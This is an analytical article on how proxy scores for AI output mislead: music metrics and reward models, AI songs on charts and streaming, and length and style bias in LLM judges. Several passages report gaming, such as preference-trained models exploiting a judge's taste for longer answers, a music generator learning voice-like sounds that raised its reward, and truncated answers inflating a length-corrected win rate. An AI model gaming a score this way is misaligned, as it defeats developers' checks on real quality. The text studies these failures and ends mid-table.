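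Coca-Cola used AI again for its Christmas advertising in 2025 and drew similar criticism. That suggests the company didn't consider the first reaction very damaging, but it doesn't show that the campaign helped. Neither the star rating nor the complaints show how the commercial affected sales or trust in the brand.

### The missing half of the chain

No public dataset seems to link AI-written advertisements to returns, complaints or long-term trust in the sellers. Meguellati and colleagues leave trust and brand attitude to future work, and the large field tests measure only clicks, costs or short visits. A small rise in false claims, like the one El and Zou found in simulated sales, could therefore accompany a higher click-through rate without appearing in any of these results.

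A randomised test like Meta's could provide the missing evidence if it ran longer. If buyers normally return 10% of purchases, researchers would need about 15,000 purchases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. At a click-through rate of 3.3% and one purchase per 50 clicks, that would take about 22 million impressions per group, or more if return rates vary widely between sellers. A large platform could supply that many, but sellers usually hold the return records, so the platform and sellers would have to combine their data.

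## Music: listening tests, learned scores and charts

When comparing two versions of a model, developers of text-to-music systems, which generate audio from a written description, seldom have even a record of which songs listeners skipped. They rely on metrics computed from the audio, or on learned scores that predict which clip people would choose. Sales and streams provide more evidence after release. Most research on the metrics and scores uses listeners' choices between short clips as the standard of quality. Those choices record appeal, so a metric could match them perfectly and still miss what musicians or long-time fans value.

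### Comparing generated music with real music

The usual computed metric is Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares a collection of generated clips with a reference collection of real music. An embedding model turns each clip into a list of numbers. FAD then summarises each collection by the averages of those numbers, μ, and their covariances, Σ, which describe how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together:

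$$\mathrm{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here *r* stands for the reference music, *g* for the generated music, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each clip were described by a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that number was tempo, and both collections averaged 120 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 20. FAD would be zero even if the reference tracks were spread smoothly around 120 while half the generated ones were at 100 and half at 140.

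Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) tested FAD by damaging music in controlled steps in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*. They added noise, shifted the pitch and timing of notes, limited a generator's context to the last short block of its own output, or reduced the variety of prompts. Each test had 11 levels of damage, which a good metric should rank correctly. On a scale where 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse, the standard version of FAD averaged 0.49, and the researchers' replacement, MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), averaged 0.84. MAD sorts clips into clusters and compares what share of each collection falls in each cluster, so it could detect the missing tempos in the example above.

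The researchers had used these tests to choose MAD's design, so they needed a separate check. Crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of clips from seven open systems, judging sound fidelity and musicality separately and without seeing the prompts. FAD's ranking of the systems correlated with the listeners' ranking at 0.14, and MAD's at 0.62.

Seven systems form only 21 pairs. FAD agreed with listeners on the order of 12 pairs, and MAD agreed on 17. All four of MAD's disagreements with listeners involved Stable Audio Open, which it ranked first and listeners ranked fifth. The paper describes MAD's correlation as statistically significant, but its *p*-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. MAD is probably the better metric, but seven systems are too few to tell by how much.

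A larger survey suggests that the embedding model matters as much as the formula. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) had 12 models generate 500 pieces each. For 100 of the prompts, they paired every model's clip with every other model's and with a human-made track that had the same tags. This gave 78 pairs per prompt, or 7,800 in all, each used for one question about which clip people preferred and one about which better fitted the description. More than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34 took part.

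In the survey by Grötschla and colleagues, listeners liked Suno v3.5, a commercial system, best. FAD with its original embedding model, VGGish, ranked it seventh of 12. With a version of CLAP, a model that learns to match audio with written descriptions, FAD ranked it third and ordered 56 of 65 pairs of models as listeners did. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, however, CLAP embeddings gave FAD no advantage. The Grötschla survey included commercial systems that were well ahead of most others, which probably made its listeners' ranking easier to reproduce.

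The same survey is a source for the claim that people prefer AI music to human music, because two versions of Suno and its rival Udio all beat the human-made tracks. The human tracks came from a collection of freely licensed music that *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes as mostly amateur. The clips were instrumental and lasted ten seconds, and the researchers cut longer tracks to the ten seconds with the most energy. The result therefore shows that young streaming users preferred ten-second instrumental clips from Suno and Udio to clips by mostly amateur musicians.

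### Scores that predict listeners' choices

FAD and MAD describe whole collections, so a developer can't use them to choose between two clips. TuneJury, which Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, makes that possible by scoring each clip. It is a reward model trained on 17,554 pairs from four public collections, including the two above. The gap between two clips' scores determines each one's predicted chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model that Bhat and colleagues used for advertising ideas. A lead of one point means a 73% chance. TuneJury picked the winner in 70.9% of 2,035 new pairs. Its accuracy was no better than chance when the two scores were nearly tied, but reached 97% in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps.

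An accuracy of 71% may be close to the limit for such data. Two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena, a public voting site. One agreed with the recorded votes on 19 pairs (63%) and the other on 21 (70%). TuneJury matched about 72% of a larger set of votes from the site.

Other learned scores have agreed less well with listeners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, tested a predictor from Meta trained on people's ratings of audio. On Huang and colleagues' pairs, the best of its four scores matched listeners' choices of the more musical clip 62.3% of the time, and its "production complexity" score matched them 48.3% of the time. The predictor also gave human recordings an average enjoyment score of 6.21, compared with 7.33 for clips by the AI system JASCO. Removing recordings tagged as low quality raised the human average only to 6.25.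 Because the predictor agrees so poorly with listeners, JASCO's higher score is weak evidence that they would enjoy its clips more than the human recordings.

#### One score, two outcomes

Kim and colleagues then used TuneJury's score as a target. The generators in this experiment turn random noise into audio. The researchers adjusted the noise in five steps to raise the score, without changing the generators. They also measured MAD, which is lower when the audio is closer to real music, and used CLAP to measure how well the audio matched the prompt.

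| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music (MAD) | Match with prompt (CLAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, 100 prompts | −0.978 → +0.578 | 4.263 → 2.048 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| SAO-small, 30 prompts | +0.159 → +0.404 | 1.070 → 1.570 | 0.196 → 0.189 |

TangoFlux improved on all three measures. SAO-small, a compact version of Stable Audio, got a higher score, but its output became less like real music and matched its prompts less closely.

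Kim and colleagues point to the starting scores. TangoFlux began with poor output, so making it sound more like ordinary music could raise every measure at once, while SAO-small began with better output and had less room for such improvements. The two generators may have been at different points on the rise-and-fall curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for text. Even after improving, TangoFlux was further from the reference music than SAO-small was after drifting, although this comparison is rough because the numbers of prompts differed.

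A high starting score can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers generated 32 clips per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. MusicGen Large's score started above SAO-small's, at +0.385, and rose to +1.370. Its MAD fell slightly, from 0.772 to 0.717, and its clips matched the prompts slightly better. Picking the best of 32 can only return clips the generator would have produced anyway, whereas adjusting the noise may reach outputs it would almost never produce by chance. But FAD, computed with the same embeddings as MAD, rose from 3.91 to 4.74, so the direction of the drift depends on the metric.

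SAO-small's decline might also be partly noise. Thirty clips is a small sample for measuring a distribution, the match with prompts fell by only about 4%, and the score rose for just 19 of the 30 prompts. For both generators, the checks also rely on the same embedding models as the score. TuneJury analyses clips through CLAP and MERT, while the prompt measure uses CLAP and MAD uses MERT, so a sound that causes an error in either model could affect both the score and the check. Kim and colleagues collected no new human judgments, so we don't know whether listeners would have noticed TangoFlux's improvement or SAO-small's decline.

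#### Training on the highest-scoring clips

The researchers also used the score to retrain a small generator, FluxAudio-S. It produced 900 clips, and they trained it on the 90 with the highest scores. They tried three sizes of training step:

| Training step | Change in TuneJury score | Change in MAD | Change in match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.166 | +0.293 | +0.019 |
| Medium | +0.369 | +0.284 | +0.027 |
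| Large | +0.416 | +0.669 | +0.023 |

The largest step raised the score only slightly more than the medium one did, but more than doubled the drift from real music. Repeating the procedure with the small step gave worse results. The score rose from −0.262 before training to −0.096 after one round, then fell to −0.222 and −0.427 in the next two. This was not over-optimisation, because the score itself fell. Kim and colleagues suggest that each round drew its training clips from a narrower range of output.

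They also argue that the drift is evidence that TuneJury captures a real preference, since random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. This evidence is weak, because a score that measured only loudness could also rise in training while the music moved away from the reference set. TuneJury's accuracy on held-out votes is much better evidence.

Five of the same researchers used TuneJury in a contest entry for the 2026 IEEE International Conference on Multimedia and Expo (ICME), described in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They trained a generator of instrumental music with each training clip's TuneJury score as an extra input, so that after training they could request music with a high score.

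One version of the generator learned to add voice-like sounds to its music. The researchers had removed the singing from its training audio but had scored the original recordings, and TuneJury's scores partly reflected whether a recording had vocals. The generator may have learned to associate high scores with traces of voices left in the training audio. Its FAD from instrumental reference music was 0.515, compared with 0.337 for an otherwise identical version whose scores came from the audio without singing. The final system still put every clip through a vocal remover three times.

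With the corrected scores, appeal as predicted by TuneJury improved along with the other measures:

| Stage | FAD | Match with prompt | TuneJury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public baseline model | 0.600 | 0.230 | −0.392 |
| New model trained with scores | 0.468 | 0.262 | +0.028 |
| After training on its best clips | 0.432 | 0.290 | +0.524 |
| Submitted version | 0.424 | 0.285 | +0.533 |

Training on the model's own best clips helped here, although a similar method had made FluxAudio-S drift in the TuneJury experiment. The contest team chose clips by their match with the prompt as well as by TuneJury's score. They also mixed the 64 winners into about 535,000 clips of real music for most of this stage, whereas the earlier experiment used only the generator's own clips. The real music probably helped keep the output from drifting. But the two studies measured distance differently, and the match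 with the prompt isn't an independent check if it was also used to select the clips.

Learned scores are becoming common training targets. *MuseCritic* (2026), for example, trains a song generator to raise the average of five such scores. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns that these scores also serve as evaluation metrics, so a system can do well on the metric it was trained to raise even if listeners disagree.

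A learned score can also lose accuracy when nobody is optimising for it. TuneJury's agreement with Music Arena votes fell to about 54% for votes from February and March 2026, and was about 64% for April. Newer generators sounded different from those in its training data. Voting had also become harder or less rewarding, and in April voters called a tie in 10% of contests and said both clips were bad in 25%. Using about 100 fresh votes to correct for TuneJury's bias towards or against each new system recovered about five percentage points of agreement.

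### What popularity measures

Sales and streams are more realistic measures than votes on anonymous clips because they come from people choosing music in their own time. They are also somewhat related to learned scores. When Kim and colleagues ran TuneJury on 106,401 tracks from the Free Music Archive, the average score rose from −1.41 for the least-played tenth to +0.08 for the most-played tenth. Across individual tracks, the correlation between score and plays was only 0.285.

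Part of the gap may arise because people are drawn to songs that are already popular. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured this effect in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), often called the Music Lab experiment. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

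Different songs won in different worlds, so the songs' own appeal did not decide everything. Visible download counts made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

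"Best" here meant most downloaded by the people who couldn't see download counts. Salganik and colleagues called this quality, but it is appeal without social influence. The experiment therefore shows that popularity can be a poor measure even of how much people like a song on their own. It did not test whether critics or musicians would rate the song highly.

In a simple model of this feedback, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The first few choices strongly affect the outcome. In the long run, one song's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so a 90–10 split is as likely as an even one. Real visitors also listen before they download, which is why the best songs in Music Lab usually did reasonably well despite bad luck.

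False counts can start the same process. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking, so the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. Some songs then gained real popularity. The best songs recovered over time, but people downloaded less music overall, probably because the false ranking led them to songs they didn't like. Faking streams can therefore attract real listeners as well as earn royalties on the fake streams.

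#### AI songs in charts and on streaming services

In 2025, "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song credited to the virtual artist Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) notes that a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart. Few country fans now buy downloads, so a small group of buyers can determine the ranking. People did pay for the song, but its chart position is very weak evidence of how listeners in general would rate it against other country songs.

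A remix in Australia is better evidence of broad appeal. *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that a producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums spent 16 weeks in a national top 20 and peaked at number two. But the song was already a worldwide hit, so, as with Coca-Cola's Christmas commercial, it is hard to separate the appeal of the AI's contribution from that of the original.

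Streaming data are harder to interpret. The French service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to PCWPlus.hu's *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report from July 2026. On the busiest days in June, these made up more than half of all uploads. Yet AI tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. If that rate still holds, genuine streams of AI tracks make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

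Listeners have not necessarily rejected the other tracks. Most new songs by people also get few plays, and Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it has excluded more than 42 million so far. Music Lab suggests that songs shown to few people will stay unpopular whatever their appeal. The low share of streams is therefore partly a result of Deezer's policy, and another service's recommendations could produce a high share.

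Other figures suggest that some AI tracks can pass as ordinary music in everyday listening, and that people do keep them without knowing it. The *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Yet among more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one. These were different groups of people, however, and one track in a large library shows very little and may have come from a playlist that someone else made.

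#### New rules for charts

Record companies and chart publishers responded in 2026 by changing which songs can enter the charts. In July, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, which represents the recording industry, published principles requiring a charting track to be "substantially human made". The three largest record companies backed three conditions: any AI tool used must be licensed for the music it was trained on, a person must have made most of the song, and its streams must not have been manipulated. Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* lists charts covering 13 countries in the Middle East and North Africa among those adopting the principles.

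Australia's rules took effect on August 31. They bar wholly AI-generated tracks and require, among other things, that people wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. McGuirk quotes Annabelle Herd, the head of the Australian industry association, calling the charts a "transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes". Herd also said a chart rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the basis of recorded music.

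Those two aims conflict. A chart that leaves out some popular songs is a less complete measure of what Australians listen to. It may still be a better prize, because a place in the chart brings attention and income. The industry can reasonably decide whom it wants to reward. Only the condition about manipulated streams addresses proxy failure directly. Fake plays raise a song's position without more real listening, and bots can promote a human singer as easily as an AI one.

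The rules may also be hard to enforce. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) argues that they focus on recordings and ignore AI-assisted songwriting. The Australian rule, announced five days later, requires human writers, but a detector that recognises artificial voices can't show whether a chatbot wrote the chorus a human is singing.

### What short clips leave out

Listeners can hear a bad mix or an unpleasant voice in a ten-second clip, but they can't tell from it whether a chorus returns at the right moment or whether the last minute is worth hearing. *The Ghost in the Keys* (2025), a study of a piano-playing AI system, explains that a song's form lets listeners understand each phrase in a wider context. In an AABA structure, for instance, the final A section gains its effect from the contrasting B section before it.

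Existing automatic measures of musical structure would be poor targets. *MusicWeaver* (2025) computes a coherence score out of 100 from five equally weighted parts: how well notes line up with the beat, how steady the tempo is, how clear the boundaries between sections are, how well motifs recur, and how consistent each section is. One bar repeated for three minutes could score 80, with full marks on everything except section boundaries. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* concludes that no accepted metric can distinguish a coherent three-minute song from one that sounds plausible moment by moment but has no overall direction.

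Huang and colleagues' test with a forgetful generator came closer to measuring this. With well-chosen embeddings, FAD ranked the levels of damage almost correctly, averaging 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the method behind MAD. FAD, the older formula, was therefore at least as good at this task. However, the clips lasted 30 seconds, long enough to reveal an abrupt change of style but too short for most song structures.

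In a few studies, people have listened to complete pieces. For *TOMI* (2025), a system that composes electronic music from a planned structure, researchers collected 73 responses to an online listening test. Participants rated the transitions between sections, then heard whole compositions and rated the clarity of their structure. The system beat its baseline on most measures. However, the test page showed the intended structure, and participants rated clarity by how well the music followed it, so a dull song could still score well on clarity.

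*Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) describes the larger SongEval collection, in which 16 experts rated 2,399 full-length songs, mostly AI-generated, for musicality, coherence, memorability, clarity and naturalness. A reward model trained on these ratings predicted 73.9% of the public's votes in Kim and colleagues' Music Arena test, slightly more than TuneJury, which was trained mainly on lay listeners' judgments. Expert judgments of whole songs therefore overlap considerably with ordinary people's choices between clips.

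The overlap may also mean that the experts' ratings of different qualities are less distinct than they look. In Grötschla and colleagues' survey, the model's coherence score predicted listeners' choices 64.2% of the time and its musicality score 65.3% of the time. The model analysed up to 30 seconds of each piece, but the listeners heard only ten seconds, which is too little to judge large-scale structure. The coherence score probably predicted their choices because it also reflects something else, such as general polish. Claude's contradictory poetry rankings raised the same doubt. TuneJury has a related limitation with full songs, because it averages its analysis over time, which removes differences between parts of a song.

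None of these listening tests included a repeat listen days later. A song with a catchy hook might win a blind comparison but become irritating by the tenth play, and people might need several plays to like a more unusual song. The "Like a Prayer" remix must have kept attracting listeners to stay in the chart for 16 weeks, but chart positions don't show whether the same people kept playing it. To check whether a song's appeal lasts, a streaming service could compare how often listeners replay AI and human songs that they first heard in similar circumstances, but Deezer's published figures include no replay rates.

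Originality has had even less attention, and the standard distance metrics can penalise it. A generator that copied the whole reference collection would get a perfect FAD of zero, while one that invented an unfamiliar but excellent style would score worse because its output was far from existing music. Huang and colleagues' diversity test doesn't solve this problem, because a system can pass it by copying many different songs. To test originality directly, researchers could compare each output with the generator's training music, then ask musicians whether the parts without a close match were any good.

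## Scoring methods that separate style from substance

An evaluator can keep using a judge that favours long answers by estimating how strong that preference is and subtracting its effect from the scores, which should leave something closer to quality. Some correction seems necessary, since *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models perform. Researchers have also tried rating style and substance separately, training better judges and changing the question judges are asked. But every remedy produces a new score that developers can also optimise for.

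### Subtracting the effect of length

AlpacaEval tests how well language models follow instructions. A model responds to 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much the result depended on length. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

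Their correction is a regression that predicts how likely the judge is to prefer model *m* to the baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The θ terms are the models' strengths, ℓ is the length of an answer, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further addition to an answer counts for less. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what it would have been if both answers had been equally long.

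If two models are equally strong, φ is 1, and the first model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the first model will win about 68% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places in the ranking as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell the most were open models trained on preferences, including one that picked the best of 16 answers and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

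The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is only weak evidence that the corrected ranking measures substance, because the site's voters also favoured longer answers.

Verbose answers still get higher corrected scores. The June 2023 GPT-4 scored 33.8% when told to be detailed and 21.6% when told to be concise, a gap of 12.2 points, compared with 13.8 before the correction. Part of that gap may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing a model's length instructions raised its corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

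The correction also created a new way to game the score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

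### Style control on a public leaderboard

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena. The usual Bradley–Terry model gains a term for each surface feature *k*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

The features *f* are an answer's length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages it contains. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so an extra 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

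Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two equally strong models, an advantage of one standard deviation in length therefore means winning about 56% of the time. This is a modest bias in any one vote, but the models were so close together that removing it moved some of them a long way:

| Model | Rank before style control | Rank after style control |
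|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The regression removes the effects of only the features it includes. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Once the regression included tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Tone mattered much less than length, though, and the coefficient for emoji was almost zero.

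A developer who knows which style features a leaderboard controls for can seek appeal through others, such as confident phrasing or a flattering opening. The same limit applies to the style control that Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes for another leaderboard. Style control also doesn't correct for careless or malicious voting. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) showed in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that poor-quality votes can make an open leaderboard unreliable even when they are only 10% of the total.

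#### When the style is what the reader wants

In the study of tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The site, now called Arena, suggests this happens when users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. In that case users asked for rudeness, and a correction that removed its effect would lower the scores of models that did the job well.

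Even length is hard to separate from content. Suppose doubling an answer's length adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, of which 0.2 comes from useful information and 0.1 from an impression of effort. The votes reflect only the total, so the regression removes all 0.3 and penalises the informative answer. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Researchers would have to vary length at random while holding the information constant to isolate the 0.1.

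Separating style from substance is much harder in literature, because there is often no separate content to hold constant. A correction for sentence length would take some credit away from padding, but also from a good imitation of David Foster Wallace's long sentences. Correcting for a cheerful tone would be unfair to a comic writer.

Regression can estimate a feature's effect on a score, but it can't show whether that effect is legitimate. For short stories it seems safe to remove the effect of bold headings, and perhaps of length when the brief sets a word count. Rhythm, imagery and vocabulary should stay in the score, even though a model can use all three to impress a judge.

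### Keeping separate scores

Wu and Aji, who found that judges forgave factual errors more readily than short or ungrammatical answers, left the features in and divided up the verdict. Their system keeps separate Elo ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, changes after each contest:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

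*S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, *E* is the result predicted from the current ratings, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. If *K* is 32 and two models start with equal ratings, a model that gives a fluent but false answer might gain 16 points for language and lose 16 for accuracy. A single overall vote would have hidden the loss for accuracy.

Separate ratings helped the AI judges assess factual accuracy but didn't help the crowd workers do so, because asking about accuracy only helps a judge who can check it. If a judge can't test a rain jacket, their "accuracy" rating will mostly reflect how credible the description sounds.

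Separate scores can also fail when someone adds them up again. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and training data, gives an example from EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard whose grader is based on Claude 3.7. The task was to write a story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Several professional writers all preferred the version by Gemini 3 Flash. The grader ranked a rival version higher, though it had four metaphors in its first five sentences and its story ended years after college.

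The grader scored the two stories on nine criteria. It favoured Gemini on the two that penalise overwriting, avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload", but favoured the rival on the other seven, including coherence and following instructions. It marked the strength of each preference with plus signs, and the rival received 28 to Gemini's three. If a bias towards ornament raises most of the scores at once, those two criteria can't offset it.

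Adding scores together also lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, so a model under training will improve whichever score is easiest to raise. A minimum standard prevents that trade-off. For product copy, an evaluator could first reject every description that contradicts the specification, then compare the rest for style.

### What a trained judge learns

When a general-purpose model is used as a judge, its scores reflect its own preferences. Researchers can replace these by training a judge on examples of good and bad writing, but the judge will then learn whatever standard was used to label them.

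#### Votes from Reddit

*LitBench*, the collection behind the reward model that led to the "galactic" stories, contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum. It counts the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one, so it measures popularity with the forum's users.

The researchers tried to remove other causes of popularity. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals were close. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, because earlier stories have longer to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A small judge trained on more than a million unfiltered pairs levelled off at a much lower accuracy than one trained on the filtered pairs, and a judge trained without the length step strongly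 preferred longer stories.

The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the votes on 73% of test pairs, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 70%. The best trained judges, built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reached 78%. Training a judge to write out its reasons before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%.

When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. These are merits in a short story on a forum, but a judge trained on these pairs may undervalue a quiet story. *LitBench* also lists influences unrelated to the text, such as an author's reputation. Filtering by date doesn't remove those influences or the tendency of early votes to attract more, which the Music Lab experiment measured for songs.

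The judge did less well on AI writing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories each for 40 of the forum's prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it had picked as best only 56.4% of the time. This advantage is probably real, but it is small for two stories ranked at opposite ends of a large batch. It gives little reason to expect that raising the score further would please readers.

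#### Corrections by professionals

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used editors' corrections instead of votes. They drew on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, ornate language and needless explanation. The writers had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The two versions of a paragraph say nearly the same thing, so they differ mostly in craft, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between two unrelated stories.

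The researchers trained a judge on 1,000 of these pairs, both to recognise the edited version and to predict the scores. They tested it on five collections of writing judgments, four from experts and one from the public. The *LitBench* researchers later ran their own judge on the same collections:

| Collection | GPT-4o | Judge trained on Reddit votes | Judge trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI texts (Synthetic Mirror) | 7.5% | 50.2% | 99.8% |
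| Stories by professionals and AI (Art or Artifice) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions (LAMP) | 37.8% | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Two human writers (Style Mimic) | 47.7% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| Public votes (LM Arena) | 55.4% | 53.8% | 51.0% |

Averaged over the five, the judge trained on edits scored 74.3% and GPT-4o scored 40.9%. The judge trained on Reddit votes was close to chance on three of the four expert collections, though it had more than 40 times as many training pairs. The judge trained on edits was no better than chance at predicting the public's votes. The texts may explain part of the mismatch, since *LitBench* contains only stories written by humans, but each judge did best on judgments like those it was trained on.

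The 74.3% may partly reflect an ability to spot AI text rather than judge quality. In the first collection, the human text was the better one, and the AI-text detector Pangram scored 100% without assessing quality. Without that collection, the judge trained on edits averages 67.9% and GPT-4o 49.3%, which cuts the trained judge's lead from 33 points to 19. OpenAI's o3, a later model with no special training for this task, averages 63.5% on the same four collections. Newer general-purpose judges may therefore have gained much of the same accuracy without training on edits.

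The best evidence comes from a blind test with nine professional writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, then generated 20 edits of each. The writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. Detection can't explain everything, because the AI-text detector Pangram managed only 56.5% on the drafts and edits.

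On average, the top-scoring edit ranked 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26, so choosing by score helped much more than editing alone. The writers agreed with the judge on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the two scores were more than a point apart. Higher scores went with better writing in both marketing copy and fiction. But the writers assessed only prose quality, so a well-written false claim could have ranked first.

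Picking one edit out of 20 also applies only mild optimization pressure. The researchers did not train a model to raise the score, and a model trained that way could learn that looking human is enough to score well. A later version of the judge may make this easier. To teach it about excellent human prose, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 paragraphs by creative-writing students published in respected magazines, all scored 7.5. These scores reflect who wrote a paragraph and where it appeared. Haverals and Martin found that names influence AI judges, and scores like these could build the same bias toward reputation into a judge that never sees a name.

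### Asking for errors or asking for the best

The question put to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compared several ways of rating translated passages from novels, including *Jane Eyre* and Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. The passages came from published human translations and from nine machine systems.

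In the most detailed format, four students marked every error, assigned it to a category and called it major or minor. The score for a passage was

$$-\frac{25N + 5M + m}{s}$$

where *N* is the number of hopelessly garbled stretches, *M* and *m* are the numbers of major and minor errors, and *s* is the number of sentences. A five-sentence passage with one major and two minor errors scores −1.4. The students also gave each passage an overall mark from 0 to 6. In a third format, best–worst scaling, they looked at four or five translations together and chose the best and the worst.

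Zhang and colleagues assumed that a published translation by an experienced translator is better than a machine's, and counted how often each format agreed:

| Judge and format | Human translation ahead of the best machine systems |
|---|---|
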